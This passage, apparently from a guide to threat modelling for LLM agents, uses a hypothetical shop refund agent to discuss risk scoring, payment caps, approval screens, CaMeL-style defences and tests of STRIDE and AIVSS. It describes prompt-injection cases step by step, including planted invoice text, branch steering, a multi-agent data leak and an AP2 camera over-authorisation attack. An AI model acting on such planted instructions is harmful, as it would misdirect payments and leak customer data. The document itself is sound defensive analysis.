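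If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds, the line is

$$-\ln(-\ln Q(n)) = \alpha + \beta \ln n$$

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three distributions, and one of those, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line here. Jones and colleagues assume a Gumbel distribution and then test its predictions.

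Suppose the shop tests 1,000 emails. One in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a wrong refund, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. As powers of ten, these chances are $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$, so the exponent shrinks by a third when emails become ten times rarer. In a straight-line extrapolation, it shrinks by a third again with each further factor of ten. One email in 10,000 would then have a chance of about $10^{-1.33}$, or 5%, and one in 100,000 about 13%. No test email came close to 13%, but the shop receives 100,000 emails every five days, so it should expect one that dangerous roughly once a week.

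Many small risks can matter as much as one large one. If each of 20,000 daily emails had a 0.01% chance of going wrong, no single email would look dangerous, but at least one would go wrong on 86% of days.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. Across all their settings, the figure was 72%. A forecast that is too low makes a system look safer than it is, and this happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the data. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

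Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because that takes little computation. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers repeatedly. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

For the shop, a factor of ten is the difference between 2 wrong refunds a day and 20, but an estimate that rough is still useful if the alternative is a guess. Testing 1,000 emails 100 times each takes 100,000 runs, though Jones and colleagues suggest reducing this by dropping queries that are clearly not among the riskiest. If almost no emails fail even once in 100 runs, there may be too few values to fit a line.

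The method also assumes that real queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study adaptive attackers or changes in use over time, and their forecasts did not extend beyond a thousand times the size of the test. The method therefore suits accidents such as the Anna Berg refund better than planted instructions.

### Does impact times likelihood fail at scale?

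Many teams rank threats by multiplying impact by likelihood. The risk priority number multiplies these by a third score, for detection. Microsoft claims that this approach "doesn't work for massively scaled systems". It argues that a behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global product, and that teams feel pressure to dismiss severe risks when their likelihood is low. It recommends ranking threats by impact alone and using likelihood to choose the response. People can review rare but severe failures, while frequent ones need automatic controls.

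The shop can test this claim on two threats. Suppose one email in a million leads the agent to tell a customer to keep using a dangerous product, and one such reply in ten causes a fire, with an average loss of €1 million. Suppose also that a wrong refund occurs once in 1,000 emails and costs €40.

If the team scores each threat per email on scales from 1 to 5, the dangerous reply might get 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, and the wrong refund 3 and 2. The products are 5 and 6, so the refund comes first. Over a year, however, the shop receives 7.3 million emails:

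| | Dangerous reply | Wrong refund |
|---|---|---|
| Events a year | 7.3 | 7,300 |
| Average loss per event | €100,000 | €40 |
| Expected loss a year | €730,000 | €292,000 |

The dangerous reply now ranks first by a wide margin. This table also multiplies impact by likelihood, but it counts likelihood over everything the agent will do. Microsoft's own example shows only that a rate per interaction is a misleading unit at scale.

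Microsoft has a stronger case when the rate is hardly known. Nobody would know that the dangerous reply occurs once in a million emails. If a test of 3,000 ordinary emails produced no dangerous replies, the rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 7,300 such replies a year. The expected loss could then be anything from almost nothing to €730 million, which is too wide a range to use for ranking threats. Impact is a better guide here, because the team knows that a fire is worse than a lost €40.

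Often the team can narrow the range by testing the inputs on which a failure would be dangerous. Suppose 20 emails a day report a dangerous product. If the team tested 3,000 such emails and found no failure, the upper bound would fall from 7,300 dangerous replies a year to about 7. The expected loss would be at most about €730,000, which the team can compare with other threats.

Ranking by impact alone can't separate two severe threats, and it can hide losses that look trivial one at a time but add up, such as wrong refunds. Ranking by expected loss treats a fire as equivalent to 25,000 wrong refunds, which many people would reject. A sensible compromise is to deal first with anything on the never-do list that could injure someone, whatever its estimated rate, and to rank the rest by expected annual loss wherever the team has a usable count.

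### STRIDE-AI scores and AIVSS

Published scoring systems handle likelihood in different ways. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's STRIDE-AI from 2026 uses the familiar product:

$$R = L \times I$$

A threat's score is its likelihood multiplied by its impact, each rated from 1 to 5. A score of 20 or more is critical, 12 to 19 is high, 6 to 11 is medium, and 5 or less is low. Likelihood depends on how easy the attack is. An attack that needs large resources and has no public tools is rated 1, and an attack that a beginner can carry out with automated tools is rated 5.

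A catastrophic threat with a likelihood of 1 scores 5 and counts as low, which is the false comfort that Microsoft describes. The scale also can't rate accidents such as the Anna Berg refund, because it measures the attacker's effort and an accident has no attacker.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested the score on a chatbot that read customers' emails. They ran 50 attack prompts three times each, and about 80% of the attempts succeeded. They rated the threat's likelihood 4 and its impact 5, for a critical score of 20. After they cleaned the incoming text and marked the emails as untrusted, 15% of the attempts succeeded, so they lowered the likelihood to 2, for a medium score of 10. But if attempts are independent, an attack that works 15% of the time has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, which is roughly the chance a single attempt had before the fix.

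OWASP's AIVSS (Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System) starts from a standard score for software flaws and raises it according to what the agent can do. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. OWASP gives the formula in two steps, which combine into

$$\text{AIVSS} = \left[C + (10 - C) \times \frac{F}{10} \times T\right] \times M$$

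- $C$ is the flaw's score from 0 to 10 in version 4.0 of CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System.
- $F$ is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1: autonomy, tools, control through natural language, use of context, nondeterminism, opacity, lasting memory, changing identity, contact with other agents, and self-modification.
- $T$ depends on how far exploits have developed. It is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical.
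- $M$ is 1 with weak or no countermeasures, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The flaw itself scores only 2.1, because the attack is difficult and does limited damage. The ten factors add up to 6.5, and a demonstration exists:

$$\left[2.1 + 7.9 \times 0.65 \times 0.97\right] \times 1 = 7.08$$

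OWASP rounds this to 7.1, which it rates as high. Its bands start at 4.0 for medium, 7.0 for high and 9.0 for critical. Because 5.0 of the 7.1 points come from the agent's capabilities, OWASP advises limiting those capabilities instead of concentrating on the flaw. This breakdown is the most useful part of the system because it shows a team where to focus. If much of the refund agent's score came from memory and autonomy, the team would focus on the notes and the payment tool.

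AIVSS is less useful for ranking. All ten of OWASP's worked examples score as high or critical, seven of them critical. OWASP warns that the scores are ranks and tells users to ignore differences within a band, so the seven critical threats are tied. $M$ can also outweigh every other factor. Strong countermeasures set it to 0.67, which caps the score at 6.7, so even the worst flaw is rated medium. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it once organisations report how well their countermeasures work.

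The scores also depend on the system. Aviv and colleagues applied AIVSS to 48 threats against a payment protocol for agents, scoring each threat separately for every deployment architecture it affected. Eight threats reached the high band in at least one architecture. They also tested whether independent raters assigned the same bands.

Neither system includes a measured failure rate. In AIVSS, unpredictable behaviour is one of ten factors, so in the example it contributes less than 0.8 points whether the attack works once in ten attempts or once in 10,000. Neither score would change if the shop's mail grew from 20 emails a day to 20,000, so the team has to record the expected number of failures per year in a separate column.

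## Choosing controls and checking them

Once the team has ranked its threats, it can answer the third question, "What are we going to do about it?" There are four classical responses, and the shop might use each of them.

- **Remove the feature.** The shop stops allowing outside images in its emails, so nobody can smuggle out an address inside one.
- **Reduce the risk.** Code checks that an order belongs to the sender before it pays.
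- **Transfer it.** An insurer covers fraud losses above an agreed amount, or the courier pays for parcels it loses.
- **Accept it.** A named manager agrees to bear a certain number of wrong €40 refunds because preventing them would cost more.

Transferring a risk only changes who pays for the damage. An insurer can pay for a house fire, but the fire still happens, so transfer doesn't suit threats that could injure someone.

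Two of the four responses in classical threat modelling, transfer and acceptance, make sense only if some risk remains. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* therefore goes too far in claiming that "traditional threat modeling assumes that risks can be 100% mitigated". The claim is more accurate for individual flaws, since parameterised queries stop SQL injection wherever developers use them. A team using a language model may have to accept a risk because nobody has a complete fix, whereas with ordinary software the reason is often that the fix costs too much.

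Microsoft recommends limiting the blast radius, the most damage that one failed or hijacked component can do. This advice doesn't depend on the historical claim.

### Controls inside and outside the model

Some controls depend on a model's judgement, including instructions in the prompt, training that teaches a model to resist planted text, and filters or classifiers that inspect inputs and outputs. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out that a filter makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to fool both the agent and the filter, but can't guarantee that the attack will fail. David C is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

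Other controls work whatever the model outputs, because ordinary code enforces them where the agent's tools act. Limits written in a prompt, by contrast, depend on the same fallible model that interprets the task, as Millstone, Akidau and Pekker (2026) explain in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*. In their system, the data owner sets the maximum access, and an agent's settings can only narrow it. The shop's finance department could likewise set the €200 limit, which the agent's developers could lower but not raise. Millstone and colleagues did not evaluate limits on totals or lasting human approvals, both of which the shop needs.

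Such limits don't cover the last line of the never-do list, since code can't reliably recognise a reply that tells a customer to keep using a dangerous heater. The shop can partly avoid this problem by having code send an email to a person if the sender has ever bought a heater. This rule will catch many harmless emails and miss emails from anyone who received the heater as a gift, so a classifier is still useful as a second control.

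### Capping the total loss

A cap of €200 per refund limits each payment but leaves the total open. If every one of the day's 20,000 emails led to a €200 refund, the shop would lose €4 million. An added cap of €2,000 a day on all refunds without a clerk's approval bounds the loss. If $C$ is the daily cap and $d$ is the number of days before someone stops the payments, then

$$\text{loss} \le C \times d$$

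A fault that nobody notices for three days costs at most €6,000. This bound needs no estimate of how often the model fails.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes checks on a single call from checks on the history of calls. The €200 cap needs only the current request, but the daily cap needs a record of earlier payments. For the bound to hold, four conditions must be true:

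- The agent can't change the record.
- Every route to the money goes through the check. If the loyalty agent can grant store credit, that credit must count too.
- The code reserves the amount before it pays. Otherwise, several simultaneous requests could all pass while the record still shows room for one.
- The cap covers any 24 hours. A cap that resets at midnight would allow €4,000 within a few minutes.

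The second condition also applies to the shop's main payment key, which can refund any amount. The shop should replace it with a restricted key if its payment provider offers one, or keep the main key in a small separate service that makes only permitted payments.

At €40 per refund, the cap covers 50 refunds a day, or one for every 400 emails. If the shop normally pays more refunds than that, honest customers will have to wait for the clerk. An attacker could cause the same delay by using up the cap with ten false claims of €200 each. The shop therefore needs to set the cap based on its normal refund volume and add a smaller limit per customer.

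### Can anyone prevent prompt injection?

In a December 2025 article for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends reducing both the likelihood and the impact of attacks, mainly through safeguards outside the model. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be a poor use for a language model, which is an argument for removing the feature.

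He also quotes a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. A customer may ask for a refund but not approve one, so under this rule the refund agent could pass on a request, but something other than the model would have to decide on it.

A second position is that a suitable design can guarantee certain properties even if the model is easy to fool. The best-known example is CaMeL (2025), from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how it works:

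1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. This program fixes which tools may run and in what order.
2. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. It returns a value, such as an email address, which the privileged model never sees.
3. A special interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Values derived from untrusted text are also tagged as untrusted.
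4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy, then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

Suppose a user asks the system to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. Text planted in that email could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The planted text couldn't add a new step to the program, and because the address is tagged as untrusted, the interpreter would require the user's approval before sending anything to an unknown recipient. Willison's two-model design from 2023 had no such tags, so it could have sent the reminder to the attacker.

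CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, whereas the refund agent gets its requests from strangers. The shop would have to derive the program from its own policy and treat the whole email as data:

```
email = next_email()
claim = quarantined_model("Which order, and what went wrong?", email)
order = look_up_order(claim.order_number)
if claim.problem == "lost" and order.status == "lost":
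    refund(order)
```

A policy would allow the refund only if the order belonged to the sender. A hidden line in an invoice could then change the order number, but it couldn't add a step that emails someone's address or make the shop refund a stranger's order. Planted text can still influence which of the program's existing branches runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. In its example, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice, and an agent programmed to close such notices clicks on it. In the shop, a customer's false report of a damaged jacket would have the same effect, since no record contradicts it.

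CaMeL's developers say they have not fully solved prompt injection, and David C cites their work as an early example of mitigation by design. These positions are compatible because CaMeL limits the effects of prompt injection but doesn't stop it from manipulating the model.

### What CaMeL costs, and how well it has held up

A program written in advance can't adapt to what the tools return, and strict policies block some legitimate work. Four later studies measured these drawbacks, using either CaMeL or an adaptation of it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026) used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested multi-agent systems. Foerster and colleagues tested agents that operate a computer through its screen.

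| Test | Result with CaMeL | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Banking tasks (Garby and colleagues) | 37.5% of tasks completed | 67% to 71% with CaMeL's policy checks off |
| All 97 AgentDojo tasks (*SecureClaw*) | 30% completed | 61% with SecureClaw, a competing defence |
| Professional tasks for several agents (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | 21.6 percentage points fewer completed, on average | The same five models without CaMeL |
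| Computer use (Foerster and colleagues) | Up to 57% of usual performance | Frontier models without CaMeL |

The last two tests used no data policies, so their losses come from planning in advance. The first two tests come from developers of rival systems, who may not have set CaMeL up as well as its own developers would. The loss may also be shrinking, since it averaged 13.4 points for the two strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested.

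Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons are unfair to these defences. In practice, an unprotected agent would need a person to approve its risky actions, but benchmarks count its tasks as completed without help. When Kolluri and colleagues counted the necessary approvals, they found that a basic defence that tracks data reduced them by a factor of up to 1.5 without completing fewer tasks, a benefit that matters to a shop with one busy clerk.

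The security results are mostly good. No attack succeeded in *SecureClaw*'s 629 attempts against CaMeL, or in the runs that Garby and colleagues completed with policy checks on. The exception is *INFUSE* (2026), which adapted CaMeL to agents that use a command line and found no measurable drop in attacks, although a defence built into the model did help. *INFUSE* limits this conclusion to its own adaptation. One possible reason for the result is that a single command-line tool can do almost anything, so a fixed list of tool calls restricts little.

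CaMeL's benefit is also harder to measure with the newest models. In one of the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks even without CaMeL. The researchers warn that attackers who adapt might do better than those fixed attacks. CaMeL's guarantee is most valuable against attacks that no benchmark includes.

The guarantee also has gaps. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL updates a value's tag only on the branch of the program that runs. A program can therefore set a variable to "rich" and change it to "not rich" only if a bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the change doesn't run, so the variable still counts as public even though it reveals that the balance is high.

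Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap between agents. They asked a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. One agent read a planted instruction in a database, and the summary carried it to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated everything it received from its coordinator as a trusted request, so it also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. The proposed fix sends instructions and data through separate channels, and no attack succeeded against it. The shop would face the same problem if its refund agent passed customers' words to the loyalty agent as instructions.

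A full CaMeL system is probably more than the shop needs. For customer-service chatbots, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a simpler design where the model only selects from a fixed list of actions. The shop's list could be "pay", "refuse", "ask for details" and "ask the clerk", and code would check and carry out the choice. They also propose a general principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger a harmful action once an agent has read it. The shop can't follow this completely because a customer's email is supposed to lead to a refund, so it still needs the caps.

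### Building approval steps

An approval step can also fail, and Microsoft's red team exploited this weakness more consistently than any other. In June 2026, Microsoft responded with recommendations for approval steps, which the shop could apply as follows.

**The screen should split compound actions into separate items.** If the agent asks to "resolve Anna Berg's complaint", the clerk should see the new delivery address, the note and the €390 refund separately. However, each part may look harmless on its own, and more items may tire the clerk. The screen should therefore also show the total for that order and any recent changes to the account.

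**Descriptions should match the actual tool calls.** Code should use the request that will go to the refund tool to build the description the clerk sees, such as "pay €390 for order 1042 to the original card". The agent's own summary could repeat an attacker's wording or leave out the amount. The clerk can still read the customer's email, shown clearly apart from the description.

**Scale approval with reversibility and blast radius.** More serious and less reversible actions need stricter approval.

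| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Save a customer note | Mostly, by deleting it and checking later decisions | None |
| Refund up to €200 on one order, within the daily cap | Sometimes | None |
| Refund more than €200 | Sometimes | The clerk approves the order and the amount |
| Send order details to an unknown address | No | The clerk first contacts the customer at the known address |

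The last action moves no money but needs the strictest check, since nobody can make a stranger forget an address.

**Trigger approval in code.** The refund tool's code should require the approval, so that the model never decides when to ask.

**Watch the number of requests.** A sudden run of claims for €201 may be an attempt to wear the clerk down.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) is a set of formally verified rules for agents. For sensitive actions, it requires a confirmation that works only once, applies to the current state of the system and is no more than ten minutes old. The shop's clerk may take two days to decide, because the ten minutes would start only when the clerk approves. If the customer's order changed before the payment, the approval would no longer be valid. *LEANGUARD* also blocks new actions while the outcome of an earlier one is unknown, which would prevent a second refund after a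 timeout.

Kolluri and colleagues reduce the number of approvals by letting a person approve a piece of text once instead of approving each action that follows from it. An email with ten tasks then needs one decision instead of ten. But the approval gives authority to every line of the text, including any the person overlooked. In a similar system that Garby and colleagues built, only two of 1,296 attempted attacks succeeded. In both, the attacker had substituted a false payment request for a file that the agent could treat as trusted. This approach is therefore safest for short texts that the person approving them can read in full.

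### One test and one log signal for each threat

Each threat needs a test before release and a signal in the logs afterwards. Limits in code are easier to test because the team can replace the model with a script that requests the worst actions. A script that requests a €200 refund every second, each on a different order, should receive ten payments and then only refusals. Controls that rely on the model need repeated runs to estimate a failure rate with an upper bound.

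| Threat | Test | Log signal |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden line in an invoice leads to a refund on someone else's order | Request refunds on orders that belong to other customers | Refunds refused because the sender doesn't own the order |
| A customer argues for an undeserved refund | Send ten versions of a claim for a parcel with a signature | Repeated claims on an order after a refusal |
| A reply leaks an address | Request emails with outside images and unknown recipients | Blocked images or recipients |
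| A false note leads to refunds | Run the same claim with and without the note | New notes that mention refunds or returns |
| The agent confuses two customers | Send emails without order numbers from customers who share a name | Searches that match several customers |
| A reply calls a dangerous heater safe | Report sparks in different words and languages | Replies to heater buyers that no person has seen |
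| The agent splits a large refund | Request two payments of €195 on one order | A second payment request on the same order |
| Claims for €201 wear down the clerk | Submit 300 such claims in one day, a few of them clearly false | Requests per hour and the clerk's time per decision |
| The goodwill loop | Run both agents on a simulated month that starts with one late parcel | Refunds supported only by the agents' own records |

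Refused requests deserve attention even though the control worked. David C notes that attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can reveal one early.

The team also has to decide in advance how to respond to a signal. Microsoft separates responses that can run automatically, such as blocking a sender or switching off a feature, from those that need human judgement. The shop could suspend automatic refunds as soon as the day's total reaches the cap, but a person should decide what to tell a customer whose address has leaked. Microsoft also suggests measuring success by whether the team learns of misuse and anomalies mainly from its logs rather than from users' reports.

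### When to reopen the threat model

Microsoft advises frequent reviews. A calendar alone isn't enough, because a change to the agent can make the threat model out of date overnight. Four events should reopen it:

- **A new tool.** The team pairs it with every source of text that outsiders can influence. A tool that issues vouchers, for example, would create another way to pay out money and should count towards the daily cap.
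- **A new model version.** Earlier failure rates no longer apply, so the team repeats every test that depends on the model's judgement. Limits in code still hold if nobody has changed the code.
- **A new data source.** The team asks who can write to it. If the agent starts to read product reviews, anyone who can post a review can put text into its context.
- **A new permission.** The team recalculates the blast radius. If the shop raised the daily cap to €10,000, a fault that went unnoticed for three days could cost €30,000 instead of €6,000.

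Some of these changes happen outside the shop. A supplier may rewrite the description of its parcel-tracking tool, and the model will read the new text in the next conversation. Microsoft recommends fixing the version of each outside tool definition, monitoring it for changes and treating the description as code. The shop should then review any difference from the approved version before the agent uses the new definition.

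## How well threat modelling finds real threats

The fourth question, "Did we do a good job?", is hard to answer because a team can't count the threats it has missed. Researchers usually measure two things:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{valid threats found}}{\text{all threats listed}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{valid threats found}}{\text{all valid threats that exist}}$$

If the shop's team listed 50 threats, 40 of them were valid, and the refund agent faced 100 in total, precision would be 80% and recall 40%. Reviewers can check precision by going through the list. To calculate recall, they would need a complete list of the system's threats, which nobody has. Studies therefore use a substitute, such as a catalogue, an expert's threat model or a set of known flaws, and the choice affects what their results mean.

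### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets an agent shop and pay on a person's behalf. In August 2026, Aviv and colleagues published a threat model of version 0.2 and several tests of that threat model.

AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. A Checkout Mandate proves to the merchant that the user agreed to a purchase, and a Payment Mandate proves to the payment companies that the user agreed to pay for it. Both have an open and a closed form. An open mandate sets limits, such as a maximum price, on purchases the agent makes while the user is away. A closed mandate authorises one particular purchase. The merchant signs the final checkout, and both closed mandates contain a hash (a digital fingerprint) of it, so nobody can attach the payment to a different basket.

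Product descriptions, tool results and messages between agents can all change a mandate before the user or the agent signs it, and the signatures don't cover any of this material.

AP2 lets companies decide how to arrange their agents and tools. Aviv and colleagues therefore defined five architectures, each of which exposes at least one threat that the ones before it don't:

1. One shopping agent deals with one merchant agent, and neither uses a tool server.
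2. Each side has its own tool server.
3. Each side divides the work among several sub-agents.
4. A marketplace stands between the shopping agent and the actual sellers.
5. Both sides use the same tool server.

They used MAESTRO to compile the catalogue of 48 threats that they scored with AIVSS. No complete public AP2 system existed, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks that covered all eight high-risk threats.

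### An $80 authorisation for a $50 camera

One of these attacks combines separate tool servers with several sub-agents. A user asks the shopping agent to buy one camera for at most $50 while the user is away.

1. A sub-agent is supposed to raise an alarm if a mandate exceeds the user's limit. An update to its instructions has loosened this rule, so it now accepts exceptions that the context seems to justify.
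2. The merchant's catalogue claims that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom", and that the payee will be settled at checkout.
3. The merchant's quote tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no payee. The agent's software turns this into an open mandate with an $80 limit and no restriction on who receives the money.
4. The approval screen describes a camera expected to cost $50 and presents the rest as headroom. The user sees no warning and approves.
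5. The merchant charges $80 for the same camera, and the agent signs the closed mandates.

Every signature is valid, and nobody has stolen a key. The attack fails if any of the first three steps is missing. Aviv and colleagues recommend enforcing the alarm rule in code outside the model and making the approval screen reject any maximum above the user's limit. The shop's refund cap works in a similar way.

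### What STRIDE-GPT found

To test their catalogue of 48 threats, Aviv and colleagues ran STRIDE-GPT, a program that uses a language model to list threats under the six STRIDE categories. They ran it with GPT-5.3 once for each architecture, and it produced 124 threats. GPT-5.5 then compared these with the catalogue.

| Family of threats | Found fully | Found partly | Not found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
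| Semantic manipulation: a mandate differs from what the user wanted | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Authority spoofing: a signature or decision appears to come from the wrong party | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Supply-chain and trust-root subversion: an agent relies on illegitimate software or a false directory | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| State-binding failures: someone reuses an authorisation or changes what it applies to | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
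| Accountability failures: the records don't show who was responsible | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| All | 19 | 13 | 16 | 48 |

STRIDE-GPT found 32 of the 48 threats (67%), wholly or partly. It did best on authority spoofing, which is close to the classical spoofing category, and worst on accountability. All 124 threats it listed matched something in the catalogue, so it added no new ones.

The 67% measures how far two searches overlap. It would equal STRIDE-GPT's recall only if the catalogue were complete, and the people who built the catalogue also ran the comparison. The lack of additions is some evidence of completeness. Ecologists estimate an animal population from the overlap between two catches, and the same formula can be applied to threats. If one search finds $n_1$ threats, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear in both, the total is roughly

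$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{48 \times 32}{32} = 48$$

This would mean that no threats remain to be found, but the true total is probably higher. The formula assumes that the searches are independent, yet obvious threats tend to turn up in both searches and obscure ones in neither. Both searches also used the same description of the protocol's stages and security properties.

The matching could have counted too many matches or too few. Aviv and colleagues checked all the matches that GPT-5.5 proposed and changed one from full to partial. They didn't check whether it had missed matches for the other 16 threats. Two outside annotators confirmed only that these 16 were valid and distinct. The generator and the judge were both OpenAI models, and *ThreatForest* (2026), a paper on a tool that generates attack trees, warns that a language model can share blind spots with the model whose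 output it rates.

Aviv and colleagues did only one run per architecture, so it is unclear how much the results vary from run to run. They also tested only one STRIDE tool. Human analysts using STRIDE might have found more of the 48 threats, or others that neither search found.

### Eight raters and two versions of a score

A separate test checked whether other people would rate the threats' severity the same way as the single rater who had produced the original AIVSS scores. Eight specialists from universities and companies each rated 15 threats from a set of 25. They filled in the components of the score without calculating the score itself, and their answers produced the original severity band in 111 of 120 cases (92.5%).

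| Agreement among the eight raters | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gwet's AC2 | 0.984 | 0.963 to 1.000 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.802 | 0.520 to 0.978 |
| Pairs of raters who chose the same band | 92.3% | 84.6% to 98.0% |

AC2 and alpha both correct for chance agreement, but AC2 is less affected when most threats fall into the same band. At most eight of the 25 threats were high, so raters could agree often by choosing medium. Both measures also count near misses as partial agreement, and on a five-band scale, ratings one band apart count as 94% agreement. AC2 is well above 0.61, the lowest value Aviv and colleagues had set as acceptable for it, but alpha's interval extends below 0.61. The raters clearly agreed, but the evidence for this is weaker than the AC2 figure suggests.

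People who follow the same scoring rules can agree on a wrong score. The rules have also changed. Aviv and colleagues used version 0.5 of AIVSS, which averages a flaw's own score with the score for the agent's capabilities. In the simplest architecture, they scored the reuse of a signed mandate 8.9 for the flaw and 4.0 for capabilities, which gave 6.3, or medium. With the same inputs, the version 0.8 formula gives 9.3, or critical. Mandate reuse was not among the eight high-risk threats they demonstrated, but it would have counted as high-risk under the newer version.

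### A scanner for the same threats

Aviv and colleagues also built a scanner with three layers. The first inspects code and settings, the second uses a language model to compare what each party's software expects from a transaction, and the third attacks a test copy of the system. They planted 18 threats in four of the architectures and ran the scanner five times on each.

| Architecture | Planted threats | Recall | Missed |
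|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tool servers | 5 | 80% | Malicious tool descriptions |
| Several sub-agents | 5 | 60% | Poisoned context; sub-agents whose steps are each valid but together exceed what the user wanted |
| Marketplace | 2 | 50% | Instructions that lose their effect during a long conversation |
| Shared tool server | 6 | 100% | None |

Each layer found at least one threat that the other two missed, which supports using several kinds of test. The scanner found 14 of the 18 planted threats, and the four it missed were all among the nine that involved semantic manipulation. One of the four, poisoned context in a system with several sub-agents, is also a step in the camera attack, so a clean scan would give little assurance against that attack.

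These numbers are small, and a recall of 50% for the marketplace means one threat out of two. The same team wrote the catalogue, built the test system and designed the scanner to look for the catalogue's threats. The team did not measure false alarms.

### The STRIDE-AI sandbox test

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz used their email-reading chatbot to test their whole 2026 STRIDE-AI method as well as its risk score. The chatbot ran on Llama-3-8b, a small open model. The method identified customers' emails as a likely route for prompt injection. The researchers ran 50 attack prompts, ten for each of five attack types, three times each. Two reviewers counted an attack as successful if the chatbot left its intended task, revealed its instructions or produced prohibited content. The table shows the results for each type before and after the fix to incoming text.

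| Type of attack | Success before the fix | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request to ignore the rules | 70% | 10% |
| Instruction split into parts | 90% | 20% |
| Manipulated context | 80% | 15% |
| Escalating role-play | 85% | 20% |
| Instructions in a retrieved document | 75% | 10% |
| Overall | 80% | 15% |

Some of these figures can't be exact. Ten prompts with three runs each give 30 trials per type, so a rate of 85% would mean 25.5 successes. The 75% and 15% figures also give fractional counts, as does the overall 15% of 150 trials. Rounding to the nearest 5% would explain this, but the paper doesn't mention any rounding.

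The drop from 80% to 15% is too large for rounding to matter. However, three runs of one prompt are not three independent attacks. If the second and third runs add no information, the 15% is compatible with a true rate of about 8% to 27% for prompts like these.

The test mainly shows that the fix worked. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz conclude that their method correctly predicted indirect prompt injection as a critical risk, but prompt injection was already first on OWASP's list for language models. To show that the method finds threats, they would have needed to compare the threats it identified with those analysts found without it.

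### Human analysts using STRIDE

Research on human analysts is older, and almost all of it concerns ordinary software. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (2015), Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen said that nobody had yet measured STRIDE's cost or effectiveness, although Microsoft used it on all its products. They had 57 master's students analyse a newspaper publisher's system. The first 41 worked in ten teams on an early design without security controls, and the other 16 worked on a similar system that already checked users' identities and permissions. The researchers counted valid threats per hour, incorrect threats and overlooked threats.

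In a classroom study, STRIDE was fairly easy to learn but time-consuming, and the students missed many threats. Such a study can show how well beginners follow a method, but experienced analysts may miss fewer threats. Without a comparison group, it also can't show whether another method would have done better.

Comparisons between versions of STRIDE have not clearly shown which works better. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), a plan for an experiment, describes one trial of the per-element method against STRIDE-per-interaction, which examines each exchange between two elements. The per-interaction teams did better, but the difference in productivity and precision was not significant. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated such a comparison because earlier results were inconclusive, and noted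 that practitioners have little evidence for choosing a technique.

A precision figure can depend heavily on how vague threats are counted. In the industrial case study *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), one team used STRIDE and another used eSTRIDE, a variant that steers analysts towards a shorter list. The STRIDE team recorded 27 threats and the eSTRIDE team 13. The assessors set aside 15 of the STRIDE team's threats as too vague to judge. For one of these, the team had agreed that someone could hack a phone but hadn't discussed how. The assessors accepted all the remaining threats as valid, so both teams had a precision of 100%. If the vague threats counted as wrong, the STRIDE team's precision would fall to 44%.

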